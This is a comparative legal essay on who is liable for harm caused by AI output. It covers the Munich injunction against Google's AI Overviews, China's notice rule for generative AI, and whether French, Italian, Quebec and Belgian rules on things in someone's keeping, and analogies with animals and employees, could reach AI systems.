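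Google argued that it had only displayed third parties' information automatically. The Munich court held that the statement was Google's own, for three main reasons. The overview had its own wording and structure, from the opening "Yes" to the closing advice. It contained statements that appeared on none of the linked pages, such as the connection with the other firms. Google had introduced the system, and only Google had influence over its algorithms.

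Both sides relied on two older judgments of the Federal Court of Justice, and the Munich court distinguished both.

In the 2018 case, about ordinary search results, the Federal Court held that a search engine could not reasonably be expected to check pages before listing them, because the internet would be practically unusable without search engines and the operator has no contact with the people who wrote the pages. The operator therefore has to act only after a specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance. The Munich court found that neither reason applied to the overview. Google could check the text against the pages it was based on without contacting anyone, and users could find their way around the internet without the overview by using the links. Google's lawyers claimed at the hearing that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but offered nothing to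 support this.

The 2013 case, about autocomplete, was more similar because the Federal Court had already treated the suggested words as Google's own content. But to keep liability from becoming too wide, the court generally held Google responsible only for violations it knew about. The Munich judges distinguished that case because autocomplete completes a question, whereas the overview had answered one.

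Google also argued that the links show users where the information comes from, and that users know not to trust AI output blindly. The court answered with a rule from press law, under which a newspaper is liable for a false headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article corrects it, because some people read only the front page. The overview likewise made a complete statement, and it gave no indication that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if users had to check every link.

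Google could not rely heavily on free speech either. Some of the statements were opinions, which German law protects even when they are harsh or unfair. The court gave this protection less weight because an algorithm had produced the text, so it didn't express a conviction held by anyone at Google. The opinions also rested on false facts. Google had to show that the damaging factual claims were true, and anonymous customer reviews were not enough.

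### Whether the victim must complain first

The court said that a check of the overview's content might be required only once somebody has pointed out that it may be unlawful. It could leave this undecided because the publishers had complained twice and Google had still not compared the text with its sources.

The court's treatment of prior complaints fits awkwardly with the rest of its reasoning. A newspaper that prints a false accusation can't avoid an injunction by saying that nobody had complained yet, so a prior complaint should make no difference if an overview is Google's own statement in the same sense. If a complaint is necessary, Google's position is closer to that of the autocomplete operator than the court's language suggests. The choice between these readings matters a great deal in practice, because a system that answers millions of questions will make many false statements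 about people who never find out.

The court decided that Google could not wait for an *obvious* violation before acting. Otherwise, the court reasoned, victims would have nobody to sue, because the linked websites had not made the false statement and Google could ignore any complaint that required investigation.

Changing the text did not end the case. German courts presume that someone who has broken the law in this way may do so again, and a defendant usually removes that presumption by promising in writing to pay a penalty for any repetition. Google had made no such promise, and the court noted that the algorithms might display the same statements again. Breaching the order can lead to a fine of up to €250,000, but German courts impose such fines only when the party is at fault. A developer whose proper filter missed one variant could therefore argue against a fine.

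The publishers won only in part. They lost on a statement that they worked with a certain debt collector, because it was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google and they had not shown it to be false. They also lost on a sentence that appeared in neither overview, though readers might at most have inferred it.

Google said in June 2026 that it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). German interim proceedings end at the regional appeal court, so the Federal Court of Justice could rule on these publishers' claims only if the claims went through a full trial.

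### Other German rulings

At least four other German courts have ruled on AI output since September 2025, each on a different legal basis or a different kind of complaint.

| Court | Date and file number | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt (regional court) | 10 September 2025, 2-06 O 271/25 | Competition law | Liability possible in principle |
| Hamburg (regional court) | 23 September 2025, 324 O 461/25 | Personality rights | Claimant won |
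| Hamm (higher regional court) | 12 May 2026, 4 UKl 3/25 | Unfair competition law | Responsibility accepted, appeal allowed |
| Munich I (regional court) | 28 May 2026, 26 O 869/26 | Company's personality right, §§ 1004 and 823(1) | Injunction against Google |
| Berlin II (regional court) | 1 June 2026, 52 O 62/26 | EU trade mark law | No trade mark use by Google |

The Hamburg case is the most similar to the Munich case. Campact, a German campaigning association, obtained an interim order against xAI after the company's chatbot, Grok, generated the false claim that taxpayers funded the association. In Frankfurt, an association of doctors complained about an AI Overview on a surgical procedure. The court refused an order because it did not find the overview wrong, but it accepted that a dominant search engine might break competition law by displaying false summaries.

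In Berlin, a seller of branded perfumes sued Google because AI Overviews had named its brands alongside cheaper "scent twins", with links to their sellers. According to *KI Flash* (2026), a note by the law firm SKW Schwarz that compares the case with the Munich one, the court held that Google had not used the trade marks in its own commercial communication, because a reasonably observant user would recognise the overview as a search format and every statement in it had a matching link to a search result.

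In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno considers the Frankfurt, Hamburg, Hamm and Munich rulings and concludes that German courts are converging on the view that a company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is responsible for what the system generates. That seems too strong, because a Berlin court, which Vetrugno does not discuss, ruled the other way four days after the Munich ruling. The Berlin case was about trade marks, where the test is whether the defendant promotes its own goods or services, so the two rulings are compatible. But they suggest that the more closely an overview follows its sources, the lower its provider's risk of liability. SKW Schwarz reads the rulings similarly and calls the line "soft".

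The next authoritative answer will probably come from the Hamm case, because that court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. But the appeal is about unfair competition law, so the federal judges could decide it without settling who the author of an AI statement is under § 1004.

### China's notice rule

China's Supreme People's Court (最高人民法院) has answered the question that the Munich court left open. Article 7 of its September 2026 Opinions covers generative AI whose automatic output infringes personality rights such as reputation and privacy. The provider is liable if the person affected notifies it and it does not promptly take necessary measures, such as stopping the output. The notice must include preliminary evidence of the infringement and the complainant's real identity.

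A user who deliberately prompts the system into producing harmful content is liable. The provider is also liable if it receives a notice and does not promptly stop the output or block the prompts.

The rule adapts Article 1195 of the Civil Code, under which online platforms must deal with users' unlawful posts once notified. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, told 央视新闻 that a provider can't predict, review and block every infringing answer in advance, because there is so much output and it depends on the training data, the model's parameters and the user's prompt. Once notified, he said, the provider can and should act. The drafters also thought that harm from generative AI closely resembled older kinds of online infringement, according to 人民法院报.

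The resemblance is incomplete because a platform can delete a post, whereas a model has no single stored sentence to delete, and a differently worded question may bring the same accusation back. The reference to blocking prompts shows that the drafters had filters in mind, but Article 7 doesn't specify how thorough the filters must be or what counts as "promptly".

A provider can also be liable without notice. The judicial committee, the court's highest decision-making body, said that judges may apply Article 1197 of the code to a provider that ignores an obvious infringement. That article makes a platform jointly liable when it knew or should have known what a user was doing. Chinese lawyers call this the "red flag" rule. The drafters put it in a separate explanatory article rather than in the Opinions, so it carries less weight than the notice rule.

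Victims who need faster help can ask for an injunction. Article 8 allows a court to order users to stop and AI providers to take measures when a delay would cause harm that is hard to repair. Si Yanli, the research office's deputy head, gave the example of somebody whose face appears in a sexual deepfake, as 中国青年报 reported in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026).

### How far Hangzhou and Munich conflict

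The provider won the Chinese case and Google lost the German one, mostly because the plaintiffs and the remedies they sought were different. Liang was a user seeking damages, which require fault under the general tort rule in both countries. The publishers were third parties seeking an injunction against Google, and § 1004 does not require fault for an injunction.

Liang would probably have lost a tort claim in Munich too. § 823(1) protects life, health, property and similar rights, but it does not cover pure economic loss. The publishers would have had a good chance in China under the new Opinions. They had sent Google evidence of the problem, and eight days later a search still brought up similar text. A Chinese judge could well have found that Google did not act promptly.

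The Hangzhou and Munich courts disagree on how much control a provider has over its AI's output. The Hangzhou court treated the provider's limited ability to foresee and control the output as a reason against strict liability, while the Munich court treated Google's influence over its algorithms as a reason to consider the output Google's own. The products partly explain the difference. An AI overview summarises a handful of web pages and can be compared with them, whereas people can ask a general chatbot about anything. But the Hangzhou chatbot also looked up documents before answering, so the products differ only in degree.

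The rulings also differ on warnings, largely because the claimants were in different positions. Liang had seen notices that answers might be wrong and could decide how far to trust them. A publisher's lost customers may have seen such a notice too, but the publisher never agreed to anything, and a warning to readers does little to repair its reputation. The Munich court did mention that the overview carried no warning, so a prominent one might have weakened part of the court's reasoning, but the text would still have contained accusations found in none of the sources.

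In China, a provider that corrects a false accusation within hours of the first complaint would normally owe nothing under Article 7. In Germany, if the Munich reasoning holds and no prior complaint is necessary, the victim could still demand a formal undertaking or obtain an injunction, because the system might generate the accusation again.

### Whether victims can get money

None of the five German rulings awarded damages. If the Munich publishers sued for lost sales, they would have to prove that Google acted intentionally or negligently and that customers stayed away because of the overview. Treating the overview as Google's own statement would help them prove negligence, because Google could no longer argue that it had no reason to look at other people's content. The dispute would then be about whether a careful company would have released the feature without automatically checking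 its text against the sources.

At least one Chinese court has held a provider liable for a hallucination. 人民法院报 (People's Court Daily) contrasts that case, in which an AI system invented a criminal charge, with the Hangzhou ruling, which found no liability.

Xu (徐伟, 2025) argues in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* that awards should generally stay low because the provider is usually only negligent and a false answer in a private chat often reaches only one reader. Xu would not make the provider pay for downstream harm from the infringing output, and would usually rule out compensation for distress. Instead of apologizing, the provider could send a correction to the users who had seen the false statement, or publish it on a dedicated page.

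The argument that few people see a false statement is strong for a chatbot but weaker for a search engine, which may show similar text to everyone who enters the same words. In the Munich case, Google's autocomplete had even suggested the search.

Sending corrections to the users who saw the false statement suits this kind of harm better than a newspaper notice, but the firm would need records of who saw it, and keeping them would raise privacy questions.

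### What older cases suggest for Japan, France and Quebec

Reported judgments on AI hallucinations about people or companies come mainly from Germany and China. In other civil-law countries, the best guide is how courts treat search engines and the press.

Japan's Supreme Court took a position between the Munich court's two categories in 2017, in a case where a man wanted Google to remove search results about his past arrest. The court held that displaying search results is partly the search engine's own expression, because the operator designed the program that selects them. But it allowed removal only where the person's interest in privacy clearly outweighs the reasons for showing the results, and the man lost. The reasoning on authorship would apply even more easily to an AI summary. For compensation, METI's treatment of image generators suggests something like a notice rule, since the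 developer's risk increases if it continues after complaints.

In 2000 France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, held that a person defamed by an abuse of free expression covered by the Press Law of 1881 can't sue under the general fault article (now Article 1240) instead. The 1881 law normally gives only three months from publication to sue. That works for a dated newspaper article, but an AI system may generate an accusation afresh for each user, and French courts would have to decide whether every answer starts a new three-month period. False criticism of a company's products, as opposed to an attack on its honour, stays under Article 1240 and its longer time limit.

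In Quebec, defamation falls under the ordinary fault rule of Article 1457, so a false statement alone is not enough for compensation. The province's information technology statute also shields hosts and search tools until they become aware that their services are being used for something unlawful. A developer sued there over an AI summary would want to count as a search tool, and the court would have to consider, like the judges in Munich, whether the summary refers users to other people's statements or is a statement in its own right.

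## Is anyone the keeper of an AI system?

In France, a victim who can't prove fault may still have a claim under the first paragraph of Article 1242 of the Civil Code, which makes people strictly liable for harm caused by things in their keeping. If the rule covers AI, victims could recover in many cases where no one was at fault.

No court appears to have applied a keeper rule to an AI system yet. The Paris Court of Appeal gave the main official view in June 2025 in *Comment réparer les préjudices économiques résultant de l'usage d'un système d'IA*, a practice sheet for judges and lawyers. It said that Article 1242 "could" apply to AI, but cautioned that there was no settled case law. For Belgium, Meunier (2026) describes the case law as almost non-existent in *Les systèmes d'intelligence artificielle autonomes mettent-ils en crise les régimes classiques*, a master's thesis at the University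 of Liège. The views on AI below are therefore untested arguments, mostly by scholars and practising lawyers.

### How French courts built the rule

The sentence about things has been in the code since 1804, but for most of the nineteenth century judges gave it no effect of its own. Industrial machinery changed that, because injured workers could rarely prove what their employer had done wrong. In 1896 the Cour de cassation applied the sentence to a boiler explosion that had killed a mechanic, according to Delebecque's university course *La responsabilité du fait des choses*. Two years later a statute moved workplace accidents into a separate scheme, but lawyers soon began using the principle in road accident cases.

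In 1930 France's Cour de cassation held that a keeper could escape liability only by proving an outside cause for which he was not responsible. Proving that he had been careful, or that the cause was unknown, was not enough. In 1941 the court ruled on the case of a doctor whose car had been stolen and had then killed a postman. It defined the keeper as the person who has the use, direction and control of a thing, and held that the doctor was not liable because he had lost all three. A separate statute has covered road accidents since 1985, but the test still applies to everything else.

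Courts presume that the owner is the keeper. Lending a thing can make the borrower its keeper, but an owner who can still control how others use it remains liable. Delebecque's examples are a firm that hires out a car with a driver, and the owner of a loaded gun who briefly hands it to an inexperienced minor.

### What the thing must have done

The victim must also show that the thing was the "instrument" of the harm, which usually means that it played an active role. Courts presume this if a moving thing hits somebody. If the thing was standing still or never touched the victim, the victim has to show that its state, position or behaviour was abnormal. In 2012 the Cour de cassation rejected a claim by a man who had fallen over a low concrete wall in a shop's car park, because the wall was in good condition and its white paint stood out against the tarmac. But a glass panel that shatters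 when somebody walks into it is abnormal, because glass panels should withstand such an impact.

On 27 November 2025, the Cour de cassation took a broad view of what counts as an instrument of harm. *L'exclusion de la garde commune dans les sports de raquettes* (Scattolin, 2026) explains the case, in which a ball hit a squash player in the eye. The appeal court in Pau rejected his claim because it considered both players keepers of the ball, and a keeper can't use the rule to recover for harm from a thing in his own keeping. The Cour de cassation overturned this decision. It held that the instrument was the racket that had sent the ball towards him, and that only his opponent had the use, control and direction of that racket.

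The court did not ask for proof of anything abnormal, even though the racket never touched the victim. Scattolin doubts that the court meant to abandon the traditional test, since the racket was moving and reached the victim indirectly, through the ball.

### Which defences remain

The keeper of a thing has the same few defences as the keeper of an animal. Force majeure, an external event that was unforeseeable and impossible to resist, removes liability entirely, while the victim's carelessness usually only reduces it. Since 2010 the keeper has not been able to argue that the victim accepted the risks.

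These defences would offer little to the keeper of an AI system that simply went wrong. A model's unpredictability, which may help a defendant under fault liability, comes from inside the thing, so it is not an external event. Under the 1930 ruling, an unexplained error also counts against the keeper.

A hacker who takes over a robot is an external cause, but the keeper would still have to show that the attack was unforeseeable and unstoppable. In 2016 the Cour de cassation held that a passenger's attempt to climb onto a departing train was not force majeure, partly because the railway often had to deal with such behaviour. In 2018 it accepted force majeure as a defence for transport companies after strangers assaulted passengers. A firm that knows people constantly try to manipulate its system with hidden instructions is in a position closer to the railway's in the 2016 case.

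### Is a model without a body a thing?

A warehouse robot or a drone is a thing, and the AI inside it doesn't change that. Software on its own is harder to classify. Suppose a letting agency screens applicants for flats using an AI service hosted on the developer's servers. The service generates a false report that an applicant owes rent to a former landlord, and she loses the flat. She has no contract with the agency or the developer.

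The text of Article 1242 favours a claimant harmed by AI software, because it refers to things without qualification. French courts have refused to limit the rule to dangerous things, things that move or things that nobody was handling. The Paris Court of Appeal also considers AI systems in a business user's keeping without distinguishing robots from software. However, a reform that the French justice ministry drafted in 2017, which Parliament never enacted, would have limited the rule to corporeal (physical) things. Lawyers can cite the draft either as evidence that the present rule is wider or as a sign of what the ministry thought the rule should mean.

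The report harmed the applicant only because somebody read and believed it. The main objection to treating a false sentence as a thing is that the publisher of a newspaper or a railway timetable would then seem to be the keeper of every mistake in it, and strict liability would displace much of the law on fault. A court could avoid this by applying the rule only to software that acts directly, for instance by blocking a bank account or opening a valve, and not to software that only provides information. No French authority has made that distinction, but it would fit the reasons for the rule better than a test of whether the thing is tangible.

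In the squash case, the court switched from the ball to the racket, which Scattolin calls a "subterfuge" to avoid joint keeping. A claimant could try a similar switch with AI by naming the computer as the instrument. This might work if the agency ran the model on its own machine. But for a hosted service, the rule would apply to whoever runs the data centre, who may have no influence over what the model generates.

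### Who controls a hosted system?

With most things, one person has the use, direction and control, but with a hosted AI service these are divided between the customer and the developer. A letting agency, for example, uses the service for its own business and decides what to ask and what to do with the answers. The developer runs the model, sets its limits, replaces it with new versions and can cut off a customer. The agency's clerk types in the question but is not the keeper, because someone who acts on an employer's orders has no independent control.

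French courts start from the principle that a thing has only one keeper at a time. According to Scattolin, people who have different powers over the same thing cannot be its joint keepers. In 2002, for example, the Cour de cassation held that a tenant, not the landlord, was the keeper of a rented property that had harmed a third party. A court that followed this principle would have to choose either the agency or the developer as keeper.

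The agency could be considered the keeper because it put the system into use and could have stopped using it. It is also the only firm the applicant is likely to know about. The Paris Court of Appeal gives the business user (the "deployer" in the EU's AI Act) as its example of a keeper.

The argument that the developer is the keeper relies on an analogy with a car hired with a driver. The customer chooses the destination, but the hire firm stays in control. The French jurist Jean Carbonnier went further and thought that a keeper must be able to master every element of the thing, perhaps including its "internal secrets", because otherwise he can't prevent the harm. In *La responsabilité civile du fait des agents autonomes*, an article on Quebec law, Vermeys (2018) uses this passage to question whether the user of a system with secret code can be its keeper at all. The same doubt applies to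 the letting agency, because nobody there can inspect the model.

If the agency had instead downloaded an open model, adapted it and run it on its own computers, it would have all three powers, like someone who borrows a car and drives it away. Who counts as the keeper of the same model could therefore depend on how the developer supplies it.

Joint keeping would suit the applicant best, since she could claim her full damages from either firm. In 2022 an appeal court in Nîmes held that the participants in a paintball game were all keepers of the ball that caused the damage. But they were all doing the same thing with the same powers, which is not true of a developer and its customer. The Cour de cassation also restricted joint keeping in the squash ruling, although it did so to help a victim.

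Meunier is more pessimistic about finding a keeper for systems that learn. The developer chooses the architecture and training data, the business user adds its own data and may retrain the model, and the end user influences the output through prompts, so none of them has all three powers. The system may also change its behaviour without anyone intervening. This point is weaker for the many systems whose parameters stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. A thing's independence has also never ruled out a keeper, since the code provides for keepers of animals.

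### Structure and behaviour

In the middle of the twentieth century, French lawyers divided keeping in two for things that can do harm through some inner force of their own. The person who handles the thing is the keeper of its behaviour, and the manufacturer is the keeper of its structure. The idea became influential after a 1956 ruling about cylinders of liquid oxygen that had exploded while a carrier was delivering them. The carrier had the cylinders but could not know what was wrong inside them. The Cour de cassation applied the distinction to a bottle of fizzy water in 1975 but refused to apply it to cigarettes in 2003.

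The Paris Court of Appeal suggests applying the distinction between structure and behaviour to AI because AI systems are autonomous. The developer would answer for the structure and the business user for the behaviour. *Vers une responsabilité civile « présumée »* (Métais, 2024), a column by a French lawyer, describes a different split, in which the hardware maker answers for the structure, meaning the physical machine, and the software developer answers for the behaviour, meaning the algorithm. The developer would thus be the keeper of the structure in the first version and of the behaviour in the second, which leaves out the business user. Métais acknowledges that the second version doesn't cover AI without a physical shell.

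Under the Paris version, the applicant would need to know whether the false report came from the model or from the way the agency had set it up. Meunier thinks this is impossible in practice, since a wrong output may result from both the original model and the data its users have added. That is probably too pessimistic for some cases. If other customers of the same service also get invented rent arrears, the structure is the likely cause. If the error appeared only after the agency had connected its own badly kept records, behaviour is the more likely cause. If there were only a single unexplained error, the applicant would not know which firm was responsible and would have to sue both.

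Lawyers needed the distinction because a manufacturer gives up control of a bottle when it sells it. A developer that hosts its own model keeps control of it, so the developer might be the keeper under the ordinary test of use, direction and control, even without the distinction. The distinction would matter more for models that customers download or that come built into a machine.

EU law may also limit keeper claims against developers. In 2002 the EU's Court of Justice held that the product liability directive can displace national rules that make producers strictly liable on the same basis, that the product was unsafe. The two French rulings that favoured the distinction predate the 1985 directive. If AI software is a product, a developer sued by a French victim as keeper of the structure is likely to object that only product liability applies. Article 1242 would then be useful mainly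 for claims against business users, which usually aren't producers, and for harm that product liability doesn't cover.

### What is abnormal when the output varies?

If a delivery robot drives into a pedestrian, she doesn't have to show that it behaved abnormally. Because the robot was moving and touched her, the court presumes that it played an active role in the harm, even if it worked as its designers intended.

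The rejected applicant has no such presumption. Métais expects victims like her to struggle, because the technical complexity of algorithms makes it hard to trace a defect to its source. But in the glass-panel cases, French judges accepted as evidence that the glass broke when it should have held, and nobody had to explain why it was weak. A report that lists a nonexistent debt could be abnormal in the same way, whatever happened inside the model.

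The developer might reply that a system generating text from probabilities will sometimes be wrong, and that an error within its published error rate is normal behaviour. On this view the model is like the white wall, which was in the state anyone would expect. The court would then have to decide whether to judge the single report or the system as a whole. Suppose, hypothetically, that one report in a thousand is wrong and that a human clerk makes more mistakes. A court judging the whole system would find nothing abnormal, and the applicant would get nothing, as under the fault rule. If the court judged the single report instead, the keeper would pay for every clear error.

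The glass-panel rulings favour judging the report, since the court did not excuse the panel just because most panels hold. But this only helps where an answer is plainly wrong. If the service had given the applicant a 60% chance of paying her rent late, nobody could prove from what she later did that the estimate was abnormal.

### Italy, Quebec and Belgium

The French rule is the broadest in this table, and Italy's is nearly as broad. The German, Japanese and Chinese rules cover only buildings and similar objects, so they do not apply to software.

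| Rule | What the victim must prove | How the keeper escapes | Purely digital AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Article 1242 | Keeping, and the thing's active role (often presumed) | Force majeure; the victim's fault usually only reduces the award | Possibly covered |
| Italy, Article 2051 | Custody, and a causal link with the thing | A fortuitous event | Unsettled |
| Quebec, Article 1465 | Custody, and an autonomous act of the thing | Proof of proper care | Disputed |
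| Belgium, Article 6.16 | Keeping, and a defect in a corporeal thing | An outside cause | Excluded |

Article 2051 of the Italian code makes a custodian liable for harm from things in his custody unless he proves a fortuitous event, a defence close to force majeure. The joint chambers of Italy's highest civil court confirmed in 2022 that this is strict liability. Custody means actual power over the thing, so hosted systems raise the same difficulty as in France. The article doesn't say that things must be physical, and elsewhere the code treats energy with an economic value as movable property. An Italian claimant can therefore argue that software is a thing, but it is unclear whether courts would agree.

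Quebec offers victims less. *Portrait-robot de la responsabilité du robot* (Lacroix, 2021) treats a robot as property in law and expects lawyers to use the general liability rules until the legislature makes special ones. Article 1465, the rule of presumed fault that covers the burst water heater, applies only if the thing caused harm by its "autonomous act". Quebec's leading textbook on liability takes "autonomous" to mean that no human directly intervened and that the object was mobile or had a force of its own. A driverless car meets this test easily, unlike a chatbot that defames somebody.

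Vermeys argues that software can also meet the test. Lawyers also take "dynamism" to mean that the thing played an active role in causing the harm, and the requirement of movement was added by judges and scholars and is not in the article itself. A law can apply to later inventions if its purpose and wording allow. The letting agency would have a further defence, though, because people intervened twice, first when its clerk asked for the report and again when somebody decided to reject the applicant. The claim would be stronger if the software had rejected her automatically.

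*La responsabilité des biens intelligents* (2023), a note by the Quebec law firm Lavery, proposes two custodians. The "front" custodian controls the object while it is in use, and the "upstream" custodian controls the algorithm that makes it autonomous. Either could be liable if its fault contributed to the harm. This division resembles the French split between behaviour and structure, but in Quebec both custodians can plead that they were careful.

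Vermeys thinks an ordinary user would find this easy to prove, because nobody can expect a reasonable person to master a complex neural network. That is true of a householder with a robot vacuum cleaner, but a business would still have to show how it chose, tested and supervised the system, using records that the victim can't see.

Belgium's civil code excludes software from keeper liability by covering only corporeal things. Article 6.16, reproduced in Thiry's *La responsabilité du fait des choses au sens large*, makes the keeper of a corporeal thing liable without fault for harm caused by a defect in it. The keeper is whoever has a power of direction and control over the thing that is not subordinate to anyone else's. According to Meunier, the 2023 bill referred only to "things", and members of parliament added "corporeal" by amendment. Belgium's highest court had already excluded incorporeal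 things under the old code, but some scholars had wondered whether the rule might reach software and AI.

Under Belgian law, a person injured by a robot must also prove that the robot was defective, even if it ran straight into her. A thing is defective if it lacks the safety that people may legitimately expect. Meunier leaves open whether this covers a system that worked well when new but began to behave badly as it learned from later data. Since the test concerns the safety of the thing and not the care of its keeper, a court could find a defect without deciding who caused the change.

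Belgian victims of purely digital AI must rely mainly on fault and product liability, because keeper liability under Article 6.16 of the Civil Code covers only corporeal things. The code's existing product liability rules also define products as corporeal, but lawyers accept that they cover software, according to the Belgian national report to the Association Henri Capitant (2025), an international society of jurists. If a delivery robot with a defective route planner knocks down a pedestrian in Brussels, she can sue its keeper under Article 6.16, but she has no such claim if the same planner runs as a phone app and directs her onto a railway line.

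## Can rules on animals, employees and dangerous activities cover AI?

Belgium's keeper rule covers only physical things, and it is not yet clear whether such rules cover software in other countries. Lawyers have therefore looked for other rules in the civil codes that could help victims who can't prove fault. Codes also make people liable for harm caused by their animals, their employees and, in some countries, dangerous activities, and AI resembles each of these in some way. A cleaning robot, like a guard dog, moves about without anyone steering it. Screening software does work that a clerk used to do. A heavy drone above a busy street, like explosives in a quarry, can hurt people however careful its operator is.

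No court appears to have accepted any of these comparisons for AI. The Hangzhou Internet Court came closest to addressing one in its ruling on the invented campus, where it refused strict liability partly because a general chatbot's output is not normally highly dangerous. Otherwise the arguments come from scholars.

A judge can apply an old rule to something new by interpretation or by analogy. Applying a rule on dogs to a wolf crossbreed only requires interpreting the word "dog". Applying it to a robot requires analogy, which means using a rule outside its wording because the reasons behind it hold there too. Civil-law judges often reason by analogy, but in several countries they may not use it to create liability without fault.

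### May a judge extend strict liability?

In August 1908 a storm tore a Zeppelin from its moorings near Stuttgart, and the airship injured a spectator. By the time the case reached Germany's highest civil court, statutes made railway companies and the keepers of cars strictly liable, but none mentioned airships. In January 1912 the court refused to extend strict liability to airships, and parliament extended it to them by statute ten years later.

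The judgment is an early example of what German lawyers call the enumeration principle, under which strict liability exists only where a statute imposes it and courts can't extend it by analogy. Most German lawyers still accept the principle, according to Mayrhofer's *Außervertragliche Haftung für fremde Autonomie* (2023), a doctoral thesis that compares liability for people, animals and machines. The Federal Court of Justice followed it in a 1971 case about a burst water main, and legislation has covered water pipes since 1978.

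The principle makes liability easier to predict and insure. Parliament can also hear experts and lay people before it declares a new risk special, and can cap liability or add particular defences. But legislation can come too late, as it did for the airship's spectator, and similar risks can fall under different rules if parliament deals with one and overlooks the other. Mayrhofer thinks the principle is generally justified, but would consider narrow general clauses in fields where legislation can't keep up, and AI is an obvious candidate.

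German judges have sometimes helped victims by shifting the burden of proof. In a 1968 case about a farmer's chickens that died after a vet injected them with a contaminated vaccine, the Federal Court of Justice refused to make the manufacturer strictly liable but required it to prove that it had not been at fault. Analogies with rules of presumed fault are therefore easier to defend in Germany than analogies with strict liability.

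The Austrian Supreme Court lets judges extend the general principle behind the country's strict liability statutes to "dangerous operations" that no statute mentions. The danger must generally come from the ordinary running of the business, so the mere chance that something could go wrong is not enough. Someone injured by a fast, heavy warehouse robot could therefore claim strict liability without a new statute. Someone wrongly rejected by a screening program would find it much harder to show a dangerous operation.

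In China, Articles 1165 and 1166 of the Civil Code impose the limit. In theory, a German court could abandon the enumeration principle, which rests on case law and scholarship, but a Chinese court would have to disregard the code to do the same.

European countries differ more on strict liability than on other areas of tort law, according to the Austrian comparative lawyer Helmut Koziol, whom Mayrhofer (2025) quotes in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*. Geistfeld, Karner and Koch (2023), in *Comparative Law Study on Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, sort the European rules into isolated provisions for single risks, general clauses and liability for things. They add that countries also differ on whether strict liability can be extended by analogy. Analogy matters most where a code has only isolated provisions. A French victim of a runaway robot doesn't need it, because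 they can rely on liability for things under Article 1242. This fragmentation is one reason why Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, calls for a uniform strict liability regime for high-risk AI.

### Is an AI system like an animal?

Under § 833 of the German code, the keeper of an animal is strictly liable if it kills or injures somebody or damages property. This originally applied to every animal, but since 1908 keepers of domestic animals that serve their profession, business or livelihood have been able to avoid liability by proving they took proper care. The owner of a pet dog that bites a child is therefore liable whatever precautions she took, while a farmer whose cow gets onto the road can avoid liability by showing that the fence was sound.

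Several German scholars want to abolish the separate liability rules for pets and working animals, but Mayrhofer defends them. In Mayrhofer's view, wild animals are so dangerous that strict liability is fair in any case. Pets are less dangerous, but they expose the public to a risk that benefits only the owner. Keeping cattle or police horses is useful to everyone, so the public can reasonably put up with some of the risk.

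Article 56 of the Swiss Code of Obligations makes the keeper of any animal liable for harm it causes unless the keeper proves that they took the care the circumstances required, or that the harm would have happened even with that care. Austrian law also presumes fault, while French law makes every keeper strictly liable.

The comparison with AI is attractive because the Federal Court of Justice describes the danger of animals as unpredictable and independent behaviour that corresponds to the animal's nature. Someone could describe a robot that learns in much the same words. The court defines an animal's keeper as the person who has the power to decide about it, pays for it in his own interest and bears the economic risk of losing it. That definition would also suit many businesses that use AI.

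German courts hold an animal's keeper liable under § 833 only when the animal acts independently. The rule does not apply if somebody throws a cat at a neighbour, because the cat is only a projectile, or if a horse merely obeys its rider. But the keeper is liable when burglars drive a horse out of its stable and it then runs onto a motorway of its own accord. By the same reasoning, a drone under remote control would not be acting independently, but a robot that a hacker let out of its warehouse would be if it then found its own way into traffic.

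§ 833 of the German Civil Code applies to animals, and German lawyers have already argued over whether it can extend by analogy to bacteria and viruses. Some scholars would apply it to laboratories that keep them, because they spread and change in ways that nobody fully controls. Mayrhofer disagrees, because nobody ordinarily calls a virus an animal, the drafters probably never considered the question, and the strict liability statute for genetic engineering caps liability while § 833 does not. These reasons are at least as strong against applying § 833 to software.

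A court might try to avoid the enumeration principle by applying to robots only the presumed-fault rule for working animals. Mayrhofer shows that this would produce an absurd result, because useful machines would come under the harsher rule. A hospital with a delivery robot would have to prove that it had taken proper care, but someone who kept a robot at home for fun would be liable only if the victim proved fault, since the strict rule for pets would still not apply. Extending both animal rules to robots would avoid this but would need an act of parliament. It would also make a householder strictly liable for a robot vacuum cleaner, while a logistics company could defend itself by proving care, although the company is usually better able to insure and to absorb the loss.

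Some codes, including Latvia's, avoid the problem of the split by having a single rule for all animals. Kārkliņš (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, tests whether Latvia's rule would work for AI. Section 2363 makes the keeper of an animal liable unless they took all the safety measures that the circumstances required, or the harm would have happened despite those measures. Kārkliņš accepts that animals are the closest comparison at first sight but concludes that the comparison doesn't solve the liability problem. Nobody knows which measures are sufficient for a system that acts on its own, and owners could defend themselves by showing that they had taken every required measure. Tracing the cause of the harm would also be no easier.

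That conclusion gives the presumption too little weight. If nobody knows which measures are sufficient, the party who must prove that they were is at a disadvantage, and under Section 2363 that is the keeper. The objection is stronger in the ordinary case, where a business bought a tested system, followed the manual and installed every update. Such a business would probably escape liability, as a careful Swiss farmer would.

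Another weakness of animal rules is that they would leave out an AI system's developer unless the developer also ran the system. They make the keeper liable because there is nobody else to hold liable, except perhaps a careless vet or breeder. With AI, the firm that chose the training data and can change the system's behaviour overnight may not be the firm that keeps the robot. In Germany, animal rules would also leave out most harm done by AI that has no physical body, because § 833 covers death, injury and damage to property but not a lost flat or a ruined reputation.

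### Is an AI system like an employee?

Most codes make an employer liable for harm that an employee causes at work, but they differ on whether the employer can avoid liability by proving that it took care. Section 831 of the German code presumes that the employer chose or supervised the employee badly, but the employer is not liable if it proves that it did both properly or that the harm would have happened anyway. Article 715 of the Japanese code has a similar defence, which courts hardly ever accept. In France, Italy and China, proof of care is not a defence.

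The case for extending these rules rests on equal treatment. A French hospital is liable if a porter carelessly runs a trolley into a visitor. If the hospital replaces the porter with a delivery robot and the robot hits the visitor, it seems wrong for the hospital to be better off just because it bought a machine. An expert group set up by the European Commission argued in 2019 for treating human and technical helpers alike when a business uses them for equivalent tasks.

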